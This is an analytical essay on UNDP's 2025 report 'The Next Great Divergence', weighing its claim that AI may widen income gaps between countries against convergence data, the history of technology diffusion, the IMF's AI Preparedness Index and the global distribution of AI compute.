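# The UNDP report "The Next Great Divergence": will AI widen inequality between countries?

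## The report and its argument

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN agency for poverty reduction and development, published the report *The Next Great Divergence: Why AI May Widen Inequality Between Countries* on 2 December 2025. UNDP argues that countries are so unequally prepared for artificial intelligence (AI), and so unequally protected from it, that AI could undo the gains many poorer countries have made on richer ones over decades. It thinks governments can prevent this, but only by acting deliberately.

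The title refers to the "Great Divergence", historians' name for the nineteenth-century split in incomes between the industrialising countries and the rest. Lorimer (2019), in *Global society at risk of growing inequalities, says UN*, reported an earlier UNDP warning that inequalities in education, climate change and technology could set off a "new great divergence".

The report is a regional study by UNDP's Regional Bureau for Asia and the Pacific, but its conclusion is about the whole world. It is separate from the Human Development Report, UNDP's annual global report, whose 2025 edition was also about AI. UNDP's *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025), a post from ten days before the launch, announces "a regional report" that builds on that year's global one.

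The report's focus on Asia and the Pacific affects how widely its conclusion applies. The region has over 55% of the world's people and includes countries as different as Singapore and Afghanistan, so it shows most of the contrasts that concern UNDP. But most of the world's poorest countries are in Africa, which a different UNDP bureau covers.

### Authors and publication

The bureau launched the report at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Thailand (FCCT) in Bangkok. Philip Schellekens, the bureau's chief economist, presented the findings. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology at New York University and the London School of Economics (LSE), joined by video. Both the club's invitation, FCCT's *UNDP Regional Bureau for Asia and the Pacific (RBAP) flagship report* (2025), and LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) list him as the principal author.

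UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence Background Papers* (2025) collects the nine background papers that support the main text. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote two, on missing data and on biodiversity. Muthukrishna and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development wrote about agriculture, health, education and transport. Shahid Yusuf of George Washington University's Growth Dialogue wrote about the wider economy. Two Indian groups, the Aapti Institute and the Digital Futures Lab, wrote about online gig work and government. The other three papers, on human security, climate and public services, came from Tsinghua University and the University of Science and Technology of China.

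Chinese institutions wrote a third of the nine papers. The press release, UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), suggests they contributed to all of them, since it credits the set to collaboration with "leading research institutions in China" and names no partners from other countries. It also quotes UNDP's representative in China, so its writers may have had Chinese readers in mind. The publication page, UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), lists a broader range of partners.

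According to a disclaimer in the background volume, the findings are not the official position of UNDP or of the governments on its board, and each paper gives only its authors' views. But UNDP's officials have promoted the thesis in the agency's name. In January 2026 they reposted a short version, UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), which the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, had published first. A second catalogue entry for the report itself, UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), is dated 19 May 2026 and has the same summary as the first.

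### The five premises

Muthukrishna and Schellekens build the case from history, through the present, to a forecast. It comes down to five premises:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies first drove countries apart. By UNDP's account there was almost no income gap between regions in 1800, and by 1900 the industrial powers were far richer and their people lived far longer.
2. AI arrives in a very unequal world. Average income in Singapore is nearly two hundred times that in Afghanistan.
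3. Better prepared countries will capture more of the gains, because they already have the electricity, connections, skills and computing power that AI needs.
4. Less protected countries will bear more of the harm, such as lost jobs and welfare systems that wrongly shut people out.
5. Policy can change the outcome.

Economists usually measure a country's average income by GDP per capita, the value of what the country produces in a year divided by its population. A dollar buys more in Kabul than in Singapore, so they often correct the figure for purchasing power, meaning what money buys locally. Schellekens (2025) made that correction in a chart of long-run incomes in *The Next Great Divergence*, his slides for the launch, but his chart of the two-hundredfold gap doesn't mention one. The gap was probably calculated at market exchange rates, and correcting for local prices would make it much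 smaller, though still very large.

UNDP organises its work around human development, which covers health and schooling as well as income. Its Human Development Index combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. A country could therefore keep pace in GDP and still fall behind in human development if AI improved medicine and teaching in other countries but not there.

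A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, is one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. Developing Telecoms' *UNDP report warns that AI could worsen development inequalities* quotes a passage in which the report ranks AI with writing, electricity and the internet. In the background volume, Catherine Tucker and Nan Clement of MIT expect a general-purpose technology to change the economy profoundly but slowly, because firms have to reorganise around it first. Their example is electricity, which households used mainly for light and which factories built for steam adopted hesitantly and piecemeal. If AI follows that course, getting the technology early matters less than being able to rebuild offices, schools and ministries around it, and this is a large part of why UNDP expects prepared countries to gain most.

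In the UNDP report, "AI" covers much more than generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code on request. The report's examples of benefits include flood forecasts in northeast India and credit scoring in Mongolia, which both use older kinds of prediction systems. The worries about office jobs and entry-level work mostly concern generative AI. This distinction matters because a country could benefit from one kind of AI and still be harmed by the other.

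The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, and on a further judgement about the relative size of opposing effects. Hardly anyone would dispute that the world is unequal, and the historical premise, even if true, is an analogy. UNDP accepts that AI can also narrow the gap between countries. Kurtenbach (2025), in *UN warns about AI becoming another ‘Great Divergence’*, quotes the report as stating that AI can "help latecomers catch up". Cheap access to a good tutor or a diagnosis is worth more where teachers and doctors are scarce. Divergence will follow only if the forces that favour the leading countries outweigh this one. Schellekens judged on his slides that they probably will, but he offered no calculation there comparing the two.

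Inequality between countries could grow even if every country gained from AI. CADE's *AI and inequality*, a summary of the report, highlights the phrase "unequal abundance" for a period in which overall progress hides widening gaps.

### Three channels and two gaps

Schellekens sorts the effects of AI into three channels: people (health, schooling, personal security and the environment), the economy (growth and jobs), and governance (how governments make decisions and deliver services). He lists dividends and disruptions for each. For the economy, the dividend is two percentage points or more of extra growth a year, and the disruptions include the loss of call-centre and factory jobs. He also notes that productivity gains could reach 3–5% in finance but stay below 1% in agriculture. That difference alone would favour richer countries, where fewer people farm.

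Two gaps determine which countries benefit from AI and which are harmed by it. The capability gap is the difference in countries' ability to gain from AI, which depends on their infrastructure, skills, computing power and institutions. The vulnerability gap is the difference in their ability to withstand its harms, including job loss, exclusion from services and dependence on foreign systems.

At the launch, Schellekens showed a table that crosses three channels with two gaps, giving six cells. The version below keeps his cells and puts one example in each. The diagnostic software example comes from Tucker and Clement's UNDP paper *Seeing the Unseen* (2025), which calls the problem "algorithmic exclusion". The other examples come from the slides and UNDP's publicity.

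| Channel | Capability gap | Vulnerability gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | Connected schools can give pupils AI tutors. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline. | Diagnostic software trained on health records that leave out rural patients works less well for those patients. |
| Economy | Six economies in the region have over 3,100 newly funded AI companies. Latecomers lack the digital networks to take part. | Viet Nam and the Philippines face job losses in exposed industries without the public money to cushion them. |
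| Governance | Singapore cut the paperwork for new parents from about 120 minutes to 15. Poorer administrations cannot modernise at that rate. | A government with weak regulation comes to rely on foreign software that it cannot audit. |

The right-hand column concerns protection more than exposure. AI could disrupt more jobs in a rich country than in a poor one, yet the poor country could be harmed more because the rich one can pay for retraining and unemployment benefit. A country can also suffer without using AI much. If an American company replaces its call centre in Manila with software, the jobs there disappear even if few people in the city use AI. Slow adoption and high vulnerability can therefore occur together, and in its summary of the report, UNDP names this combination as the possible trigger of divergence.

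Some of the evidence that UNDP cites for the vulnerability gap does not compare countries. In the Brookings article, UNDP reports that 4.7% of women's jobs in one sample were highly exposed to automation, against 2.4% of men's, and that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 5%. These figures concern gaps between women and men and between generations. The employment figure also comes from US data, as Schellekens noted on his slide, so it does not show that poor countries suffer more. To support a claim about inequality between countries, UNDP would also have to show that poorer countries have more people in the exposed groups or fewer means of protecting them. That is plausible, but it is the part of the argument that most needs evidence. Premise 4 therefore starts with weaker support than premise 3, for which UNDP can at least cite comparisons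 of internet access and skills across countries.

### How firmly UNDP puts the claim

The report's title includes the word "may", and several of UNDP's statements are similarly cautious. The report's landing page, UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, defines the next divergence as "a potential period of rising inequality between countries". According to the Brookings article, the forces driving countries apart "may dominate". Schellekens opened his presentation in Bangkok with what he called a humility check, noting that Socrates distrusted writing and Thomas Edison expected films to replace books. He told the audience that nobody has a crystal ball and that the aim was to map "plausible pathways" somewhere between hysteria and hype, according to UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025).

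Other statements go further. On one of the slides after the humility check, the same forces are "likely to dominate", which is much stronger than "may". At a press briefing in Geneva on the day of the launch, Schellekens said AI is "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). He added that rich countries would feel the effects too, through threats to security and undocumented migration. UNDP went furthest in the November post, which described the divergence as "already upon us" unless countries took corrective action at once, as if it were both present and avoidable.

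Press offices write more boldly than economists, so readers can discount the November post accordingly. The shift in Schellekens's own wording is harder to explain, since he went from "plausible pathways" to "heralding" on a single day. His slides probably give the fairest reading, which is that without deliberate policy, AI is more likely to widen the gaps between countries than to narrow them.

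Even that version is hard to test. UNDP's slides, press release and landing page give no probability or size for the divergence, and the closest they come to a date is "the next generation". The prediction also depends on policy, but UNDP does not specify how much policy would be enough. Nearly every government now has some policy on AI, so if the gaps narrowed, UNDP could credit good policy and keep its thesis. The premises are easier to check, because data already exist on how earlier technologies affected the gaps between countries, who is prepared for AI and who uses it.

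## What divergence between countries means and whether past technologies caused it

UNDP begins its argument with the claim that earlier general-purpose technologies at first made countries diverge. Economists can check this against two centuries of income records, but they still disagree about parts of the answer, partly because two countries can converge on one measure and diverge on another in the same year.

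### Ratios and dollar gaps

Suppose a rich country, A, has an average income of $60,000 growing at 1.5% a year, and a poor one, B, has $6,000 growing at 4%. A's income is ten times B's, and the absolute gap is $54,000. The ratio is multiplied by 1.015/1.04 each year, so B catches up after ln 10 ÷ ln(1.04/1.015) years, or about 95.

Now suppose AI adds 1.5 percentage points to A's growth and 0.5 to B's. B then needs about 159 years to catch up, 64 more than without AI. AI has helped the rich country more, but B is always richer than it would have been without AI. The ratio also still falls every year, so the countries are converging more slowly rather than diverging.

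The ratio rises only if A grows faster than B. B's growth starts 2.5 points higher, so AI would have to add over 2.5 points more to A's growth than to B's. If B still gains 0.5 points, A has to gain more than 3, over twice its gain in the example. The ratio would also rise if A grew 3% and AI pushed B's growth below 3%, for instance by destroying an export industry.

| Position after 25 years | A's income | B's income | Ratio | Absolute gap |
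|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, for comparison | $60,000 | $6,000 | 10.0 | $54,000 |
| No AI | $87,100 | $16,000 | 5.4 | $71,100 |
| AI adds 1.5 points to A and 0.5 to B | $125,600 | $18,000 | 7.0 | $107,600 |
| AI adds 3.5 points to A and 0.5 to B | $203,200 | $18,000 | 11.3 | $185,100 |

The absolute gap widens in every case. Even without AI, A's income rises by $900 in the first year and B's by only $240, and the gap grows for about 55 years, to roughly $84,000, before it starts to close. In the 159-year case, it grows for about 132 years. Dollar gaps matter, for example to someone deciding whether to emigrate. But a forecast that AI will widen them is very unlikely to prove wrong within a lifetime, so the UNDP thesis is interesting mainly as a claim about ratios.

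Schellekens also describes the starting point as a ratio. He puts the gap between Singapore and Afghanistan at nearly 200-fold, the widest range of any region. With B's growth lead over A, a country 200 times poorer than another would need about 218 years to catch up. But the ratio compares only the two extremes at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether countries are diverging. Singapore and Afghanistan could move further apart while all the countries between them converged.

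### Many countries at once

For a whole set of countries, economists use two standard tests. Beta convergence means that poorer countries grow faster on average. To look for it, economists fit a line through the data:

growth = a + b × log(starting income)

Beta convergence means that poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. Sigma convergence means that the spread of incomes between countries shrinks, usually measured by the standard deviation of log income. Beta convergence can occur without sigma convergence, because wars, price slumps and other shocks may widen the spread as fast as catch-up growth narrows it.

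Researchers must also decide whether to weight countries equally or by population. Equal weighting counts China as much as Mauritius, which suits the question of whether poor countries in general are catching up. If researchers weight by population, China and India get over a third of the total weight, and the result is closer to how people have fared.

Whether inequality between countries has risen or fallen can depend on how it is measured. Paul and Sumner, two development economists, measured it since 1990 with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have the same average income and approaches 1 when one country has everything. When every country counts equally, the coefficient fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015. When countries are weighted by population, it fell further, from about 0.68 to 0.44. But when they removed China and India from the weighted figures, it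 rose from about 0.55 to over 0.62 by 2024.

Paul and Sumner conclude that convergence was largely an artefact of growth in China and India. That is right for the weighted measure, but it can't explain the fall in the unweighted one, in which China and India are only two countries among many. More likely, many smaller countries caught up while some populous poor ones didn't. Much of sub-Saharan Africa belongs in the latter group. In *Are the Poorest Catching Up?*, Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros put the region's growth in income per head at 0.8% a year since 1990, half the world rate.

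China's effect on the population-weighted measure will also reverse. While the average Chinese income was below the world average, growth in China reduced inequality between countries. Global Issues' *World Inequality Still Rising Despite Some Convergence* (2024) points out that once China passes the world average, further growth widens its lead over the countries below. A population-weighted index could therefore start to rise in the coming years because of China's growth, even if AI has no effect.

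### Two centuries of incomes

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz's book *The Great Divergence* (2000) popularised that name for the nineteenth-century split. He argued that the most advanced parts of China, such as the Yangzi delta, had living standards comparable to England's well into the eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead only afterwards.

According to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, average income in Western countries (including Japan) was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses these figures as its benchmark. The growth of the ratio supports UNDP, but the 1820 ratio doesn't fit its claim that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800. A nearly twofold gap is small by today's standards, but it existed before steam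 engines had reached most of the world. Records for a smaller set of countries suggest that divergence began as early as the sixteenth century.

The economist Lant Pritchett called the long trend "Divergence, Big Time" in a 1997 paper of that name. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018), he estimated that from 1870 to 1990 the income ratio between the richest and the poorest countries rose about fivefold, and the absolute gap between the richest country and all others rose about tenfold.

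The ratio began to fall at about the time his paper came out. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, ran the beta test for every starting year from 1960 to 2010 in three standard datasets. They found either divergence or no clear pattern for starting years up to 1995, and convergence in all three datasets for later ones. They counted each country equally, so the result doesn't depend on the size of China and India. India still illustrates the change. After correction for local prices, average income in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017.

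Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found the same shift when they measured growth over ten-year periods. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. Each rate is the slope of a fitted line, so it gives the difference in annual growth between two countries whose incomes differ by a factor of about 2.7.

The convergence was slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that, at the pace of 2000 to 2019, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the distance to its long-run income level. Their slope implies that a country with a tenth of another's income grew only about 0.9 percentage points faster. The slope that Kremer and colleagues found for 2005 to 2015 implies about 1.6 points. Both are well below country B's 2.5-point lead in the example above. This matters for UNDP's thesis because even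 a modest bias in favour of rich countries is enough to reverse such slow convergence. In the example, if AI gave the rich country one extra point of growth over the poor one, B would catch up decades later. The same extra point would more than cancel the average lead that Patel and colleagues measured, and incomes would slowly begin to diverge.

The two teams differ on whether the spread of incomes has also narrowed. Kremer and colleagues find that it has been shrinking since the early 2000s. Patel and colleagues see it shrinking only since the 2008 financial crisis, and not meaningfully.

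### How solid the convergence is

*Converging to Converge?* (Acemoglu and Molina, 2021) objects that Kremer and colleagues got their result by leaving out country fixed effects, terms that let each country have its own long-run income level for reasons researchers can't observe. With those terms included, countries have converged quickly toward their own levels since 1960, with little change around 1990. Kremer and colleagues confirm the calculation but think it doesn't suit their question, because the fixed effects absorb the differences between countries that they want to track. When they let each country's long-run level change from decade to decade, they found that those levels had also moved closer together since 1990.

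The simpler test suits UNDP's purposes better, because a country that quickly approaches its own permanently low income level isn't catching up with other countries. Acemoglu and Molina's objection is stronger as a warning about forecasts, since it gives a reason to doubt that poor countries' prospects have changed permanently.

Global Issues raises a less technical objection, that high commodity prices lifted poor exporters between 2004 and 2014 and observers mistook the boom for a trend. Kremer and colleagues found that the trend survived when they removed resource-rich countries. That answers much of the objection, though a commodity boom can also help neighbours and trading partners that aren't rich in resources.

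Kremer and colleagues also traced the convergence to faster growth in the poorer three-quarters of countries during the 1990s and early 2000s and slower growth in the richest quarter, which went from the fastest-growing group in the 1980s to the slowest since 2000. If AI revived growth in rich countries, it would remove one of these causes and make convergence less likely to resume, even if poor countries lost nothing.

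The gains were also uneven, and Schellekens fairly describes the period in a slide as a "Great Convergence" that was "only great for some". Middle-income countries grew faster than both the rich and the poorest, and both teams found stronger convergence when they left out sub-Saharan Africa. The poorest countries did become less prone to economic decline. According to Patel and colleagues, income per head shrank in 42% of low-income countries over the 1980s but in only 16% over the 2010s. *Growing Pains?*, another comment on the Kremer paper, adds that inequality inside countries rose over the same period, so the world's poor gained less than the averages suggest.

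The newest figures show that convergence has stalled for many countries. Both of Paul and Sumner's global indices have been flat since about 2015. In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) forecast that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India would together have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the income gap with advanced economies. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) attributes much of this to a run of shocks since 2019, including the current energy crisis. Between 2019 and 2025 the gap in income per head between low-income and advanced economies widened by about 10%, according to the World Bank's *The post-pandemic recovery*, and in more than a quarter of developing economies income per head was still below its level before the pandemic.

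China is still catching up with the United States. Its income per head, adjusted for local prices, rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, according to an article on interest.co.nz, while India's living standards are catching up only slowly.

UNDP is right that there are gains to lose, but many of the poorest countries began losing them before AI could have had much effect. This will make the thesis harder to test. If incomes keep diverging over the next ten years, economists will have to separate the effect of AI from those of debt, war and energy prices, which were already widening the gap.

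### Technologies that arrive but go little used

Income records show when countries diverged, but not whether technology was responsible. To address that question, Schellekens included a chart in his backup slides based on a 2018 paper by Comin and Mestieri in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. They measured how technologies spread using two quantities. The adoption lag is the number of years a technology takes to reach a country after its invention. The intensity of use is how much of the technology the country ends up using, relative to Western countries and adjusted for the size of its economy.

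They had data on 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanised spinning of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. The measures are physical ones, such as tonnes of steel, numbers of computers and telephone lines. For each technology in each country they fitted a curve. Leaving out its controls for wages and for general economic trends, it has this form:

log(use) = intensity + log(GDP) + trend + b × log(years since arrival)

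A country's use of a technology grows steeply just after the technology arrives and then levels off. On a graph of use over time, a later arrival moves this curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. If use is still climbing steeply in one country when it has levelled off in another, the first country must have got the technology later, so researchers can estimate the lag from the bend in the curve. This method works only if the curve bends in the same way everywhere. Comin and Mestieri tested that assumption and could not reject it in 94% of cases. They discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, often because the data began too late to show the bend, and kept 1,189.

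Technologies took an average of 42 years after their invention to reach a country, but newer ones arrived much sooner. Spinning machinery took 130 years on average, and the internet took 6. This lag also shrank faster outside the West, by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, compared with 0.8% in Western countries. But the gap in how intensively countries used the technologies widened. Non-Western countries used them at 47% of the Western level on average, and this relative use fell by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented, or about 40% over a century.

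To see how these trends would affect incomes, Comin and Mestieri put them into a growth model. In the model, the best available technology improves slowly until 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine, and much faster after that. Countries differ only in how long they take to adopt technologies and how intensively they use them. Comin and Mestieri then removed one change at a time.

| What changes between countries | Growth in the income ratio between the West and the rest, 1820–2000 |
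|---|---|
| Maddison's historical estimate | 3.9-fold |
| Both lags and intensity change as estimated | 2.95-fold |
| Neither changes from its pre-industrial level | 2.1-fold |
| Only intensity changes | 3.5-fold |
| Only lags change | almost none |

With both trends included, the model reproduces about three-quarters of the actual divergence. Long lags caused about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, when the rest of the world waited decades for machines that the West already had. In the twentieth century, shorter lags alone would have narrowed the income gap, bringing the ratio in 2000 close to its 1820 level. The ratio kept rising because poorer countries used the newer technologies much less.

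This is the best historical evidence for UNDP's thesis, specifically the version in which access to a technology does little good without heavy use. But Comin and Mestieri say they don't try to explain why use diverged, so a bad government or a colonial ruler may have kept a country from using electricity and also kept it poor in other ways. The trends also count each technology equally, which gives liver transplants the same weight as electricity.

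The trend in intensity is also less steady than the single figure of 0.5% suggests. By their estimates, the average country used cars at about 27% of Western intensity and telephones at 34%, but the internet at 47% and personal computers at 55%. The gaps are widest for technologies from the decades around 1900. The gap for digital technologies is large but no longer growing.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the method to 31 technologies by adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. It also finds a widening gap in intensity of use for technologies invented before 1990, but a narrowing gap for those invented later. It estimates that developing economies use 4G at 135% of the rich-country level.

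The measure is too weak to support this conclusion, which would be excellent news for poorer countries. The only technologies in the later group are 2G, 3G and 4G, and for these the data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. That is closer to measuring a technology's arrival than its use. Fink and colleagues also had to discard all but 98 of their 251 estimates for these technologies. For cellphones and the internet, where the data don't rely on coverage, they put developing economies at around 43% of the rich-country level. Their results confirm that networks now reach poor countries quickly, but leave open whether people there use them as intensively as people in rich countries do.

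### Is AI like the steam engine?

Technology may have driven much of the Great Divergence, but AI might not repeat it, partly because historians have other explanations for what happened. Pomeranz emphasised coal and empire. England had coal near its industrial centres, and the Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber that Europe could not have grown on its own land, much of it produced by enslaved people. If he is right, geography and conquest caused much of the first divergence, so it is a poor guide to the effects of AI.

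Comin and Mestieri note that world trade collapsed after 1913 and didn't regain its earlier level until the 1970s, but incomes kept diverging throughout. This counts against the idea that trade drove the whole process. It is only weak evidence against explanations based on coal, which matters mostly for the start of the divergence, or on the lasting political effects of colonial rule.

UNDP's better reply is to concede the point about causes. One society had coal and colonies that others lacked, and these determined who could make use of steam. UNDP makes the same kind of claim about AI, with electricity, skills and computing power in place of coal. But if the outcome depended on such particular advantages, we can't use history to predict how large the next divergence will be, because nobody knows whether today's advantages will prove as decisive or as hard to acquire. They may be easier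 to acquire, since a country can train programmers and rent computing power abroad, whereas it could not make coal.

Many economists would argue that the main cause of divergence is institutions, such as secure property rights, honest courts and governments that people can remove. Good institutions could explain both why a country adopted machines and why it grew rich, in which case technology was only the means by which institutions raised incomes. This objection fits easily with UNDP's argument, since its capability gap already includes institutions. But there is some evidence that weak institutions hold countries back less than they used to. Kremer and colleagues found that around 1985, a political rights score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.6 percentage points more annual growth over the next decade. By 2005 to 2015, the association had almost disappeared. They suggest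 tentatively that poor countries' institutions may have improved past the point where they do the most harm, or that the older studies may have found patterns that were not real.

The mobile phone is the usual counterexample. It reached the average country within about 14 years of its invention, and many people who had never had a landline got a mobile. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* gives some of the reasons: phones become more useful as more people own them, manufacturers and developers design for the conditions in which people will use them, and the hardware quickly gets cheaper. The second and third reasons could also apply to AI, though the first may not. The best objection to this counterexample is the estimate above that developing economies use cellphones less than half as intensively as rich ones. A phone is also useful as soon as someone buys it, without other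 changes. If the larger gains from AI come only after firms and ministries reorganise around it, as happened with electricity, the phone is the wrong precedent for those gains. It may still be the right precedent for uses that need no such reorganisation, such as a farmer getting advice about a sick goat.

The strongest objection to comparing AI with steam is that AI can travel over networks that already exist. Fink and colleagues report that Americans accounted for over 70% of the traffic to generative AI at launch but only about 25% a month later. The adoption lag is now close to zero for anyone with a connection, which largely removes a cause of about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. Much of what people associate with the "Great Divergence", with factories in Manchester and none in Bengal, is therefore unlikely to happen again in that form.

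The twentieth century is a closer and less comforting parallel. Adoption lags were already shrinking then, but the income ratio still rose because poorer countries used the new technologies sparingly once they had them. There are reasons to expect the same of AI. World Bank economists warn in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) that many developing economies lack the computing infrastructure, technical expertise and local-language data to benefit fully. However, the experience with computers and the internet suggests that the gap in use may be no wider than before. To tell which way AI is going, we need to know how many people in each country use it, how often, and for what kind of work, as well as whether they have access to it.

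## How unequally countries are prepared for AI

People need electricity, an internet connection, a device and enough skill to make use of the answers before they can benefit from AI. To build or adapt AI systems, countries also need data, public institutions that can supervise software, and compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them). UNDP's capability gap covers all of these. Countries differ greatly on every one, but they can import some of these more easily than others, so the number of things a country lacks may be a poor guide to how much it will gain.

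### Connections, devices and skills

Schellekens took his figures on connections and skills from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, in September 2025. A quarter of the region's people are offline, and only about 25% of city dwellers and under 20% of people in the countryside can use basic spreadsheet functions. These regional averages show that many people are unprepared, but not how much preparedness differs between countries.

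In his Brookings article, Schellekens also applies the spreadsheet figure too broadly when he cites it again as the share of rural people "capable of basic digital tasks". Many people who can't write a spreadsheet formula can send a voice message or look up a price, and they can instruct a chatbot in ordinary language. The figure is a better guide to how many people could use AI for office work and check the results.

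In South Asia, the rate of smartphone ownership is as much as 40% lower among women than among men, according to UNDP. The 40% is a maximum rather than an average, and it would mean that three in ten women owned one if half of men did. The figure probably comes from the 2025 *Mobile Gender Gap Report* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Schellekens cites that report on his slides for a chart of five Asian countries surveyed in 2024. The gap is within countries, and it affects inequality between them only because a country where few women own smartphones will have fewer AI users overall.

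Schellekens notes that many low-income countries still struggle with electricity, but he gives no figure in the article. The problem is probably worst outside his region. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* reports that many African countries lack the reliable electricity that AI education requires.

A country can also pay to train programmers who then leave to work in richer countries. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* uses LinkedIn profiles to track where AI specialists move. In 2024, India had a net loss of about 1.6 AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members, while the United Arab Emirates had a net gain of 4.1 and Luxembourg 8.9.

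Data and research are harder to compare. UNDP worries that poorer countries lack the registers a welfare system would need to find the people it should help. Research output follows income less closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 0.8% of English-language AI publications from 2024 to sub-Saharan Africa and 8.3% to South Asia, slightly more than to North America. More than a third of the publications could not be assigned to any region, so these shares are rough.

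### The IMF's preparedness index

UNDP's main evidence that countries are unequally prepared is the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It gives 174 economies a score between 0 and 1, as of 2023. A method note, the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, explains how the IMF's economists build the score. They first put each indicator on a common scale:

scaled value = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

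If internet use ranged from 10% to 100% of people, a country at 55% would score 0.5. The economists then average the indicators within each of four components, and average the four results.

| Component | Indicators listed | Examples | Weight of each indicator in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, landlines, cost of access, reliability of the post | 1/40 |
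| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, science graduates, retraining, social protection | 1/44 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, bank credit, tariffs | 1/24 |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | Adaptability of the law to digital business, quality of government | 1/8 |

This method gives one perception survey about the law's adaptability as much weight as five measures of infrastructure combined. The IMF checked its weights with principal component analysis, which derives weights from the data, and got equivalent results. This supports the IMF's choice of weights, but it also suggests that the indicators within each component rise and fall together, as they would if they mostly reflected a country's general level of development.

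The scores rise with income. Singapore has 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.63, India 0.49 and Bangladesh 0.38, according to NDTV. infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024) quotes the IMF as saying that wealthier economies tend to be better equipped to adopt AI than low-income ones.

Some of this follows from how the IMF builds its index. It measures the cost of internet access as a share of national income per person, so a country can raise its score just by getting richer, even if its networks and prices stay the same. Landlines, bank credit and research spending also tend to grow with income. The index also includes retraining programmes and social protection, which belong to UNDP's vulnerability gap. When UNDP uses the index as evidence for the capability gap, it partly counts protection against AI as an ability to gain from AI.

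The index doesn't measure electricity, compute or how well AI models handle local languages. It also leaves out some of the countries that matter most to UNDP's case. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, among others, because it had too little data, so the published scores probably understate the full range of preparedness. Taiwan lost its score in the same revision, although a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes virtually all the leading AI chips.

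No one yet knows whether the index predicts gains from AI. The IMF's note doesn't test this, and it warns that the institutions an economy needs to adopt AI widely are also still unknown. It also advises against using the scores to rank countries. World Bank researchers have found that a number of countries score higher than the structure of their economies would predict, so the index contains some information beyond general development. But the researchers were trying to explain the scores and did not study what countries gained from having them. A good test would compare countries with similar incomes but different scores to see whether the better prepared ones gained more from AI over several years.

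For now, the IMF's index mostly reflects how rich countries are. UNDP could reply that this is its point, since a country needs schools, networks and credit to use AI well, and rich countries have more of them. That argument is reasonable even without the index, which adds little to it.

### Who has the compute

Compute is much more concentrated than connections or skills. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI used customs records on AI chips to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

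China's figure is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (An H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, implying a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at about 17.1 million at that time, so China would have had about 12%, a distant second even with smuggled chips included.

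Older figures are less reliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, drew its country shares from a dataset that covered only 10–20% of the world total. Counts of facilities can mislead even more. Stanford HAI's list of data centres, which it warns does not account for size, puts Germany and the United Kingdom ahead of China. University of Oxford researchers counted "cloud regions", the clusters of data centres from which large providers rent out computing. Their results, as reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, make the United States, China and the European Union look about equal.

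| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres of all kinds, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Germany 529, United Kingdom 523 |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 26 | 22 | European Union 27 |
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

The Oxford count better shows which countries have any AI compute. The team found 132 cloud regions with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had chips suited to training models, and nine had only chips for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Brazil was the only country with one of these regions in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

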